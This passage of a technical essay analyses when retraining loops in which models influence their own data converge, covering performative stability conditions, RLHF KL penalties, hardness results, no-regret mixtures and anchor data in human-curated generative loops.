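Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions fails, some loops never settle. One of their examples drops strong convexity. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be βyθ, and suppose that deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to Lθ. If the first model is 0.1, every outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes every outcome negative, so the next model is +1, and the models then alternate between −1 and +1 forever. This happens however weakly people react, even if L is 0.001, because the loss is a straight line in θ and its minimum is always at one end of the range. In the notation of the theorem, γ is zero and the gain from data to model is infinite.

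A loss with a kink can cause similar swings, since a small change in the data may change its gradient abruptly. The squared loss (y − θ)² with outcomes y = 1 + Lθ illustrates the limit on ρ. For this loss β equals γ, so ρ = L, and retraining gives θ(t+1) = 1 + Lθ(t), which is the one-number loop again. At L = 1, θ grows by 1 every round, so there is no fixed point.

The sensitivity assumption fails when people act on a cutoff. Suppose θ is a prediction between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no prediction is performatively stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can change whether a patient is treated.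 They call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". That seems right for a hospital with one cutoff for everybody, but a chatbot's users are less uniform. If a million people each have their own threshold for giving up on a product, a slight change in the model changes the decisions of only a few, and the data as a whole may still change smoothly.

These examples prove that a loop can fail when the assumptions don't hold, but it can also converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model on 18,357 real records. Applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get better scores. Only the weakest reaction they tried, L = 0.01, satisfied ρ < 1, but retraining also converged for other small values of L. It diverged when L was large.

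### Small steps and limited data

Repeated risk minimisation assumes that the developer finds the exact best fit to unlimited data. Real developers take gradient steps on samples, so the first question is whether those steps still converge when the data keeps shifting.

Gradient steps converge to θ* if ρ is below 1 and the steps are small enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by imagining that the developer already had the data that θ* would produce. Gradient steps on those data would lead to θ*, with a pull of at least γ · ‖θ − θ*‖. The current model's data give a slightly different pull, and the reasoning in the proof shows that the error is at most Lβ · ‖θ − θ*‖. When ρ is below 1, this error is always smaller than the correct pull, so the model still moves toward θ*, though not necessarily in a straight line. Convergence is still geometric, but slower than with exact refitting.

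Sampling noise slows convergence or increases the amount of data needed. If the developer updates on a single data point at a time, with steps that shrink at the right rate, the average squared error after k steps falls only in proportion to 1/k. If the developer instead refits fully to a finite sample each round, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the model gets within a chosen tolerance of θ*, but their proof requires ρ below ½ and a sample size of the order of 1/(L × tolerance)^m, where m is the number of dimensions in a data point. With L × tolerance = 0.1 and m = 20, that is about 10²⁰ data points per round. Text has far more than 20 dimensions, so this guarantee is useless for a chatbot, although a typical loop may need much less data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves an efficient finite-sample guarantee with no limit on ρ, but it applies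 to a developer who picks at random among the models from all rounds instead of serving the latest.

The developer also decides how often to release. In the analysis that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, releasing after every update works best when people react weakly. When they react more strongly, making many updates offline between releases is faster but takes more data overall. Cursor's Tab loop was closer to releasing after every update.

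### Hardt's stable signal

Keeping ρ below 1 by assuming that people barely react is no help to a platform whose data mostly reflect its own choices. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers that case. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Let s be a video's underlying quality, which doesn't depend on the model, and let f be the model's current prediction. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

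a·s + b·f,

where a is the strength of the stable signal and b is the strength of the model's influence. (Take watch time relative to some benchmark, so that it can be negative.) The platform trains its next model to minimise the squared error plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction. For a video with average watch time m, the prediction p that minimises (p − m)² + δp² is m/(1 + δ), so

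f(t+1) = (a·s + b·f(t))/(1 + δ).

Each video therefore follows its own one-number loop, with gain b/(1 + δ). Take a = 1 and b = 1.5, so that the model's influence outweighs the signal. Without a penalty, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and then about 8.1 times the signal, and it keeps growing. A model at −2 times the signal is performatively stable, because a prediction of −2s produces a watch time of s − 3s = −2s. But retraining moves nearby models further away from this fixed point. For example, a model that starts at −1.9 times the signal goes to −1.85 and then −1.775. The stable model also gives the best videos the lowest predictions.

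With δ = 1, the gain is 0.75. The same model now goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16 times the signal, and converges to twice the signal.

Training usually includes a penalty like δ to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty also reduces the gain, so it helps even with unlimited data. In the terms of the earlier theorem, squared error has β = γ = 2, and people's sensitivity L is b. The penalty raises γ to 2(1 + δ) and doesn't change β or L, so ρ falls from b to b/(1 + δ). When b is positive, retraining settles down for any δ above b − 1, so a developer needs only an upper limit on b to choose a safe penalty.

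The penalty makes the predictions less accurate. At the new equilibrium the model predicts 2s, but people watch for s + 1.5 × 2s = 4s, twice as long as predicted. A larger penalty would make the loop settle faster but push the predictions even further off. Hardt responds that the ranking stays the same, since every prediction ends up as the same multiple of quality, and that may be enough for a platform that only has to decide which video to show first.

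The KL penalty in RLHF reduces the gain in much the same way. In the exact solution, the policy's log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by κ, the penalty's weight. Suppose people come to like what they see often, so that each unit added to the policy's log-odds adds h to the next reward gap. The loop gain is then h/κ. With h = 0.05, the gain is 0.5 at κ = 0.1 and 1.25 at κ = 0.04.

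If developers measure divergence from the previous round's policy instead of from a fixed reference, the new log-odds equal the old ones plus the reward gap divided by κ, and the gain becomes 1 + h/κ. This gain is above 1 for any positive h, however large κ is, so a stronger penalty slows the runaway but doesn't stop it.

### What a straight-line response leaves out

Hardt's assumption still allows the model to completely change how often people see each video, provided that none disappears from the data, because the best prediction for one video doesn't depend on how common the others are. This requires a model flexible enough to fit every video separately. A smaller model has to trade errors on rare videos against errors on common ones, so its best predictions depend on the frequencies. The signal and the model's influence may also drift over time. If the gain stays below a fixed number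 less than 1, the effect of the starting model still dies out, although the loop may follow a moving target instead of settling.

This analysis depends mostly on the assumption that the response is affine, meaning that raising the prediction by one unit always adds b to the outcome. Real responses level off, because people have only so many hours to watch and a rating can't exceed five stars. This might halt a runaway loop at some high level, and it can create several fixed points where the straight-line formula gives only one. Hardt partly deals with this by applying the assumption to log-odds instead. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, the probability then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, while the log-odds follow the same recursion as before. The same approach works for a choice among many options, which is how a language model picks its next token. The loop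 is still unstable when the gain is above 1, because the log-odds run away and the probabilities get stuck near 0 or 1.

Influence may also vary from item to item. Hardt shows that the loop converges if the largest absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, but the final predictions may not rank items by quality. With a = 1 and δ = 1, a video with quality 1 and b = 0 settles at a prediction of 0.5, while a video with quality 0.6 and b = 1.5 settles at 1.2. The worse video ranks higher because it gains more from promotion. The same could happen with a chatbot if flattering answers gain more from repeated exposure than candid ones do.

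### Can the theorem cover a neural network?

For a language model, θ is a list of billions of weights. L would be how far people's prompts and ratings move per unit change in those weights, β the most that changing one comparison could change the gradient of its loss, and γ the least curvature of the loss in any direction. L and β are very hard to measure, and no positive γ exists because the loss isn't strongly convex. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. So if the original weights minimize the loss, the swapped weights do too, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. The theorem therefore gives no value of ρ.

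People react to a model's outputs and never see its weights, which suggests measuring everything in outputs. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, do this for classifiers. Many losses that are badly behaved as functions of the weights are strongly convex as functions of the prediction, and squared error is one of them. If M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, their condition for convergence is

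√C · L · M/γ < 1,

where C limits how much rarer any input can become after deployment. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed the factor √C by measuring the distance between two models on the data that people actually produce. They also showed that training on the average of the last two rounds' data, instead of the latest round alone, can raise the limit on LM/γ from 1 to about 1.155 when C is close to 1. Pooling comparisons across rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did, may therefore help a little with stability as well as with noise.

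The price of this approach is a stricter definition of L. Mofakhami and colleagues replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which compares the probability of each data point before and after a change of model:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ L² · ‖f − f′‖².

The divergence is infinite if the new model leads to data that were impossible under the old one. A chatbot would break the assumption if even a few of its users invented a new kind of request. The proof also assumes that training always finds the best network, and that some network can produce the average of any two networks' outputs. Real networks of fixed size generally lack this averaging property, and without it retraining is guaranteed only to get close to the stable predictions. In the paper's experiments, which used real data with simulated reactions, neural networks did reach stable classifiers.

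Their condition gives a rough idea of what a reward model would need. The model's loss is −log σ(gap), as before, and its prediction is the gap between the two scores. Suppose the developers cap the gap at B points in either direction. Then M = σ(B) and γ = σ(B) · σ(−B), so (leaving C aside) the condition reduces to L < σ(−B), where σ(−B) is the smallest chance of winning the reward model can predict. L must be below 0.12 with a cap of 2 points and below 0.007 with a cap of 5. L covers the whole route from reward model to policy to users to new comparisons, and it could easily exceed either limit in a typical RLHF loop with a small κ.

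Another approach allows non-convex losses but proves less. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe Li and Wai's result that stochastic gradient descent on a smooth, non-convex loss reaches a model whose average gradient, on the data that the model itself produces, is close to zero. Further small steps would therefore hardly change the model. But a flat stretch of the loss also has a gradient near zero, and a full refit from a fresh start might produce a quite different model. The result doesn't give a unique endpoint or a factor by which deviations shrink each round, so there is no Lyapunov function of the earlier kind, and two developers who started from different models could end up with different products.

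All of these conditions depend on L, and few researchers have measured how people react to a real deployed model. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute this to how difficult the experiment is. A developer sees only the data that follow from the model it released, and people may take years to adjust their behaviour. In most studies, researchers therefore add an invented reaction to a real dataset, as Perdomo and colleagues did with the credit records, and so choose L themselves.

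## What happens when the model strongly influences its own data?

Once ρ reaches 1, the contraction proof no longer applies. Retraining may still converge, but it may also cycle forever or run to the edge of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable model still exists, however large L is, if L is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the developer keeps the parameters within a bounded range. Sometimes a stable model exists only because of the bounds. For example, the loop θ(t+1) = 1 + θ(t) has no fixed point, but if the developer caps θ at 10, θ climbs to 10 and stays there, because the best fit to the data would be 11 and 10 is the closest permitted value. The capped model is performatively stable, although most people would call it a runaway loop stopped by the cap.

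### Stable models that retraining misses

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan et al., 2026) gives a simple example at ρ = 1. The loss is ½(x − z)², and people respond to a model x with data z = −x. With each retraining, a model that starts at 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. The stable model is 0, which the developer could find by averaging any two successive versions.

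The overreacting loop for answer length, x(t+1) = −1.2x(t) + 4.4, is worse because it swings ever more widely around its equilibrium of 200 words. But a developer could still find the equilibrium by choosing which lengths to deploy. If the developer deploys 300-word answers, the next version produces 80-word answers, so the equilibrium is below 300. Deploying 100-word answers leads to 320-word answers, so the equilibrium is above 100. Deploying the midpoint, 200, leads to 200 again. This halving method works for any continuous loop with a single number, whatever the gain.

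With many parameters, a similar method works as long as ρ is at most 1. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no stable model then lies on the side of the current model opposite to the direction in which retraining moves it, so each trial lets the developer discard that side. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail. They also extend the method to values of ρ very slightly above 1.

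### Why the search becomes hard

Beyond that point, the search becomes hard in a way also seen in game theory. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in the class quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, is PPAD-complete.

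Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria, and they consider a fast algorithm unlikely. A model is approximately stable if a developer would seem to gain no more than a tolerance ε by changing it, judged on the data that the model itself produces. Their hard cases have a quadratic loss, an affine response from people, and ρ no higher than 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for ε = 0.001.

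The proof disguises a game as a retraining loop. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. If q is above ½, the first player gains by raising p, and if p is above ½, the second gains by lowering q. Now treat p and q as the two parameters of a model, and suppose that people's response to the model is a small step in the directions that would benefit the players:

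z = (p + s(q − ½), q − s(p − ½)).

With the squared loss, retraining moves the model to z. A stable model is therefore a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change, and here that pair is p = q = ½. Each round of retraining rotates the model's deviation from this point and multiplies its length by ρ = √(1 + s²). When s = 0.1, ρ is about 1.005, so the model spirals slowly away from the stable point.

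Matching pennies is easy to solve by hand, but the same construction can encode games with thousands of players, and a fast method for finding stable models would solve those too. Making s smaller brings ρ closer to 1 but also shrinks the gains from changing strategy, so the tolerance has to shrink in proportion.

Bounds on the parameters can make a stable model hard to find even when the response is affine. Without them, the developer would only have to solve a set of linear equations. But with bounds, each parameter of the stable model may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3^d combinations for d parameters.

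PPAD-hardness would no longer be evidence that the problem is intractable if somebody found a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that holds even if such an algorithm exists. If the response need not be affine, and a developer can learn about it only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining produces, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with d, even for ρ slightly above 1.

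### Hard in the worst case, easy in some others

These results rule out (or make very unlikely) a method that is fast for every possible population, but they don't show that any particular population is difficult. Hardt's model of watch time is also affine, and its gain can be far above 1, yet two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable model. In the earlier example without a penalty (a = 1, b = 1.5), the first two changes were 1 and 1.5 times the signal, so their ratio gives b. Solving f = 1 + 1.5f then gives the stable model, f = −2. A developer might not want this model, since it ranks the best videos last.

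Hardt offers a more useful method for this case, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Retraining multiplies every part of the predictions by b, but only the part that tracks quality also receives a fresh contribution from the stable signal, so the rest shrinks after rescaling. As the process settles, each round multiplies the rest by b/(a + b), which is 0.6 in this example and would still be below 1, at 0.9, if b were 9. As with the penalty, the ranking is right even though the predicted watch times are wrong.

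The trick works because influence has the same strength for every video. In strategic classification, people alter their records to get a better decision. Nobody has settled how hard it is to find a stable model in the standard version of that problem, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier than in their general problem. I don't know of any evidence on whether a chatbot's users resemble the videos or the games.

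A developer can also try to bring ρ back below 1. A stronger penalty does this, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may eliminate the equilibria worth finding. Another way is to use data that the model doesn't affect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if such data make up a share α of every round, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, so α = 0.4 would lower it from 1.5 to 0.9.

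### When no stable model exists

All of this assumes that the data change continuously, which fails when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which offered extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jumped at that cutoff.

Take the loss ½(x − z)² again, with x between −1 and 1. Suppose people respond with z = −1 if x is at least 0 and with z = +1 if it is lower. For instance, x might be a chatbot's warmth, where users ask for the coldest style if the model is neutral or warm, and for the warmest style if it is cold. As with the 0-or-1 predictions earlier, retraining alternates forever, here between −1 and +1, and no single model is stable.

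Developers can avoid this problem by deploying more than one model. In a mixture, the developer picks a model at random for each user, with fixed probabilities, and pools everyone's responses. The mixture is stable to within ε if no single model would fit the pooled data more than ε better than the mixture's models do on average.

Retraining alternates between the models −1 and +1, but an equal mixture of the two isn't stable. Users of the −1 model respond with +1 and users of the +1 model respond with −1, so the average loss is ½ · 2² = 2. On the same pooled data, x = 0 has a loss of only 0.5, so the developer has a good reason to switch. An equal mixture of −0.01 and 0.01 is much closer to stable. Its users still respond with +1 and −1, but its average loss is ½ · 1.01², or about 0.51, and the best alternative is still x = 0, with a loss of 0.5. Switching would reduce the loss by only about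 0.01, so the mixture is stable to within that amount. If the developer did deploy 0 for everyone, all the users would respond with −1, and retraining on those responses would start the alternation again.

### Stable mixtures from no-regret learning

A developer doesn't need to know where the cutoff is to find such a mixture. In online learning, an algorithm chooses a model θ(t) each round before seeing that round's data z(t). Its regret after T rounds is the loss it has accumulated minus the loss that the best single model would have accumulated on the same data:

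Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − min over θ′ of Σ ℓ(z(t); θ′).

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that Regret(T)/T falls to zero, even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm deploys is performatively stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the random samples. This holds for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

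The proof starts from the regret guarantee, which limits how much better any fixed alternative θ′ would have done on the samples z(1), …, z(T). Stability concerns how much better θ′ would do on the full distributions D(θ(1)), …, D(θ(T)). Since z(t) is drawn from D(θ(t)), the difference between the two comparisons has mean zero in every round, even though θ(t) depends on earlier rounds. So the regret guarantee carries over to the distributions. This works even when people react to the model, because the regret guarantee already holds against an adversary who reacts to the algorithm.

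Retraining only on the latest data is not a no-regret algorithm. In the example with the cutoff, its loss is 2 every round, compared with 0.5 for x = 0, so its regret grows by 1.5 per round. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. Starting from 0, it deploys 0, −1, 0, −1/3, 0, −1/5 and so on, and an equal mixture of the first 100 models is stable to within 0.036. This is a stronger argument for pooling old comparisons with new ones, as Anthropic and Meta did, than the small improvement in the limit on ρ.

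### How many deployments does it take?

For ordinary gradient steps on a convex loss, the guarantee after T deployments is 1.5 · GD/√T, where G is the largest gradient and D is the width of the permitted range. If GD = 1, bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. That would take nearly 13 years at Cursor's pace of one round every five hours, or 4,500 years at OpenAI's pace of five major updates a year. Farina and Perdomo point out that deployments can be scarcer than data, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

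In September 2026 they published a method that needs about d · log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Each round, it deploys a model near the middle of the region still under consideration, measures the average gradient on people's responses, and discards the side where that gradient indicates a higher loss. In the cutoff example, the developer first deploys 0, gets responses of −1, and discards everything above 0. The developer then deploys −1/2, gets responses of +1, and discards everything below −1/2. After ten deployments the latest model is −1/512, and an equal mixture of it and 0 is stable to within 0.001. Retraining on all past data would need about 5,600 rounds to reach the same level of stability.

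With more parameters, the cuts continue until no alternative beats every deployed model by more than ε when compared with each on that model's own data. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that some set of probabilities makes the deployed models a stable mixture, and a computer can find those probabilities without more deployments. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for tolerances below roughly 1/d, no algorithm can succeed with far fewer deployments in the worst case.

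For a credit model with ten parameters and ε = 0.001, d · log(1/ε) gives about 70 deployments, while the gradient bound with GD = 1 gives 2.25 million. For a language model, the gradient bound is smaller. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, so even with ε = 0.01, d · log(1/ε) gives 37 billion deployments, or 21 million years of five-hour rounds. The gradient bound doesn't grow with d, so 22,500 deployments would still be enough if the loss were convex.

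But a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and Farina and Perdomo show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. In their counterexample, whichever mixture the developer chooses, some alternative beats it by at least 0.25.

One part of RLHF does satisfy the assumption. If developers retrain only the final linear layer of a reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights. The policy, the users and their ratings are all part of D, which can be arbitrarily complicated. But with 4,096 weights and ε = 0.01, the new method needs about 19,000 deployments, only slightly fewer than gradient steps need. At Cursor's pace, either would take more than ten years.

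### What a stable mixture leaves open

A mixture can be stable while the latest model keeps changing. When a developer retrains on all past data with the squared loss, round t moves the model by at most a constant divided by t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the model may never settle. The guarantee covers an average over the whole history and gives no Lyapunov function for the sequence of versions. If ρ is at most 1, Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of the mixture found by their method gives a single stable model. Averaging fails when users' responses switch at a cutoff. The average of 0 and −1/512 is just below zero, so all its users respond with +1, and retraining moves the model to +1.

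Using the mixture also means keeping old models in service and assigning people to models at random. Two students with identical records might get different predictions, and only one might get help. The mathematics also requires that people respond to the model they are given, regardless of what others get. But chatbot users compare answers online, and if some start asking for the version their friends have, the data no longer come from the separate distributions D(θ).

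*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the theorem to data that depend, again in any way, on every model deployed so far. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arrived. If the developer had deployed a fixed model from the start, people might have developed different habits and produced different data.

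The paper also presents its theorem as an explanation of why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. I think this overstates the result. The loop capped at 10 runs away until it reaches the cap, yet an average over enough of its models is as stable as the theorem requires. The theorem limits the developer's incentive to change the model, but not how far the model has already moved.

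Developers often share users, so each one's model changes the data that the others collect. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that such systems can converge when every developer makes small updates, but that larger updates can make them unstable and eventually chaotic. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Narang and colleagues guaranteed convergence for n developers if √(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) is below 1. If ρ = 0.4 for every developer, six developers meet this condition but seven don't, even though each of the seven loops would converge on its own. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, an equal mixture of the models from all rounds is stable for any number of developers. To reproduce that mixture, however, all the developers would have to go back to their models from the same randomly chosen round.

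## How much fixed data does a loop of human choices need to stay stable?

The conditions for convergence so far depend on how strongly people react to a model, which is hard to measure. In one common kind of loop, we can instead write down exactly how people's choices change the next model's data. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, and developers can train new models on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that keeps learning from people's picks among its own outputs. The paper assumes that people's preferences never change.

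### How picking changes the model

Each round, the model produces K random candidates for a prompt. A person picks candidate x with probability e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates, where r is the reward. For K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers then train the next model until it reproduces the distribution of the picks. If p_t(x) is the probability that version t produces output x, then

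p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other random outputs of the same model. The factor K appears because x has K chances to be among the candidates. An output that wins one time in K has H = 1, so its share stays the same. A rare output that always wins has H close to K, which is the most that picking can multiply any share in one round.

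As K grows, H(x) approaches e^(r(x)) divided by the average of e^r over the model's outputs. Each round then changes the log-odds of one output against another by the difference between their rewards. The exact solution of RLHF changes them by that difference divided by κ. So, as Ferbach and colleagues point out, t rounds of picking have the same effect as one round of RLHF with κ = 1/t, which is 0.02 for fifty rounds.

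People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. To model this, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term ε to each candidate's reward. When K is very large, an output's success depends on Q(x), the average of e^(r(x)+ε). This average favours outputs that divide opinion. If half of all raters score an answer at +1 and half at −1, its Q is 1.54, the same as if everyone scored it at 0.43. It therefore beats an answer that everyone scores at 0.4, even though its average score is 0.

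### Four regimes

If developers mix in an anchor, a share α of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref:

p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H(x).

Zhao and colleagues analyse four cases:

| | No anchor (α = 0) | With an anchor (α > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite K | Converges to the best-rated outputs, but a tiny reward error can change the result completely | If α > 1 − 1/K, converges to the same distribution from every start, and small reward errors have small effects |
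| Infinite K | Same as for finite K | Starting from the reference model, converges for any α > 0 if that model sometimes produces the best-rated outputs; small reward errors have small effects |

Nobody can compare infinitely many candidates, but this case is easier to solve and approximates a very large K.

Without an anchor, the loop has the Lyapunov function V = −log s, where s is the total share of the best-rated outputs. V never rises and eventually falls to zero. Suppose outputs A and B start at 50% each, K is very large, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. A's log-odds grow by 0.1 per round, so after 50 rounds its share is about 99.3%, and V has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007. With K = 2, A's log-odds grow about half as fast, and its share after 50 rounds is about 93%.

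This convergence does not protect against mistakes in the reward. If A's reward is 0.1 lower than B's, A ends up with about 0.7% of the probability after 50 rounds. But B wins only 52.5% of direct comparisons with A, so a small quirk in how an interface displays the two outputs could reverse their order. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some outputs have rewards just below the highest, an error large enough to close the gap can move all the probability to outputs that would otherwise have vanished. If there are always outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to the highest, an arbitrarily small error is enough.

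Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect with a model that generates small images in ten classes, such as planes and cats. They simulated human choices with a reward based on an image classifier's confidence in each image. The reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

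### When two groups want different things

Conflicting preferences can also prevent a collapse to one kind of output. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop without real data in which each pick follows the reward function of one of two groups, chosen at random. They prove that the loop can keep both groups' favourites if the groups' preferences differ enough. Zhao and colleagues' random term doesn't represent groups with consistent tastes, because it varies independently between candidates.

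Suppose 70% of picks come from people who prefer A by g points, and 30% from people who prefer B by the same amount. As A becomes common, A's supporters increasingly have to choose between several copies of A, so their picks raise its share less. B's supporters still promote B whenever they see it. For very large K, A's share settles at

(0.7e^g − 0.3)/(e^g − 1),

which is 72% for g = 3 and 93% for g = 1. Below about g = 0.85, A takes over completely.

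Even with a large g, the loop can be sensitive to small reward errors. If A's supporters have two favourite answers and B's supporters rate both equally low, such an error can decide which of the two survives.

### Where the 1 − 1/K threshold comes from

Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between two models by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outputs. If this distance is d, we can pair the two models' random outputs so that they differ only a fraction d of the time. Two groups of K paired candidates then differ at most Kd of the time, and the picks can differ only when the groups do. The anchor contributes the same data to both models, so

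distance after one round ≤ (1 − α)K · distance before.

The loop gain is therefore at most ρ = (1 − α)K. This bound is below 1 when α is above 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for K = 2, 0.75 for K = 4 and 0.9375 for K = 16. A service that offers four images would need more than three quarters of its training data to come from the anchor. Picking can multiply an output's share by up to K, so there must be enough anchor data to offset that growth.

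For example, let K = 4, and suppose that people almost always pick A when they see it, but that the reference data don't contain A. With α = 0.5, if the model starts by producing A once in a thousand outputs, A's share roughly doubles each round at first and settles at about 46%. If the model never produces A, the share stays at zero, so the loop has two equilibria. With α = 0.8, A's share shrinks by at least a fifth each round, so the only equilibrium is one without A.

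### Robustness and improvement

Zhao and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, reward errors of at most η change the model by no more than ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)) in total variation distance, however many rounds follow. With K = 2 and α = 0.75, ρ is 0.5, so errors of up to 0.1 change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 2.5 percentage points. With α = 0.55, ρ is 0.9 and the limit rises to 22.5 points.

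The anchor also limits how much people's choices can improve the model. In each round, an output's share is at most α times its reference share plus ρ times its current share. If the loop starts from the reference, no output can become more than α/(1 − ρ) times as common as it was there. Ferbach and colleagues had already proved that the KL divergence from the reference is at most the logarithm of this ratio. With K = 4, the cap is 4 times the reference share at α = 0.8 and 1.5 times at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, an excellent answer that makes up 1% of the reference could never exceed 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues still prove that the average of Q ends up above its starting value, unless all the starting outputs are already among the best.

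The example with two outputs and very large K shows the same trade-off, with a reference split evenly between A and B:

| Anchor share α | A's final share if its edge is +0.1 | A's final share if its edge is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 5% |

A small anchor of fixed data lets the model benefit more from people's choices if they really prefer A, but a larger one limits the damage if A's edge comes from an error. The developer sees the same choices in both cases, so they can't tell which anchor size is better by collecting more.

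Mixing in reference data also preserves its faults. Every output keeps at least α times its share of the reference data, so if 2% of the reference answers are harmful and α = 0.75, at least 1.5% of the model's answers will be harmful, even if nobody picks a harmful one.

The anchor has to cover the prompts that people use. Zhao and colleagues note that their results hold for each prompt separately, so the share α has to be present for each one. This may explain why safety data had so little effect in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. If the added data contained few conversations like those about therapy or booking tickets, the effective anchor share for such conversations was close to zero.

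The theorem covers only small errors, and deliberate manipulation can cause larger ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments in which real data moved the model closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect it from malicious choices.

### Retraining without selection

The loop needs much less fixed data when nobody selects the outputs. Research on this case mostly concerns model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the degradation of generative models as developers train successive generations on more and more AI-generated data. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare kinds of data.

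Hardt analyses a language model that learns partly from its predecessor's unselected text and partly from fresh real data, which make up a share α. Let P_t be the model's next-word probabilities and P* those of the real data. With unlimited data and exact training,

P_{t+1} − P* = (1 − α)(P_t − P*).

Without selection, the loop gain is 1 − α, where α is the share of fixed data in each round, so any constant α above zero keeps the loop stable. With α = 0.1, less than 10% of the initial error remains after 22 rounds. The share can also shrink towards zero, as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. A share that falls like 1/t meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/t² doesn't. When people pick among four candidates, α = 0.1 gives an upper bound of 3.6 on the gain, which doesn't guarantee stability because it is above 1.

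Keeping all the old data slows this process, because each new batch becomes a smaller part of the pool. If every round adds the same amount of data, Hardt shows that the error falls roughly like t^(−α). With α = 0.1, halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have passed. If each dataset replaces the previous one, halving the error takes only seven more rounds. Pooling old comparisons can help a loop with strong feedback, as the results on no-regret learning showed, but here it preserves old errors.

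Real datasets are finite, so sampling errors can also build up. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, fitted repeatedly to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples without separating the two. They prove that any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough for the estimates to converge to the truth. But when more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly than it would with real data alone. This fits Hardt's formula, because t^(−α) falls more slowly than ordinary sampling error, which falls like t^(−1/2), when α is below one half.

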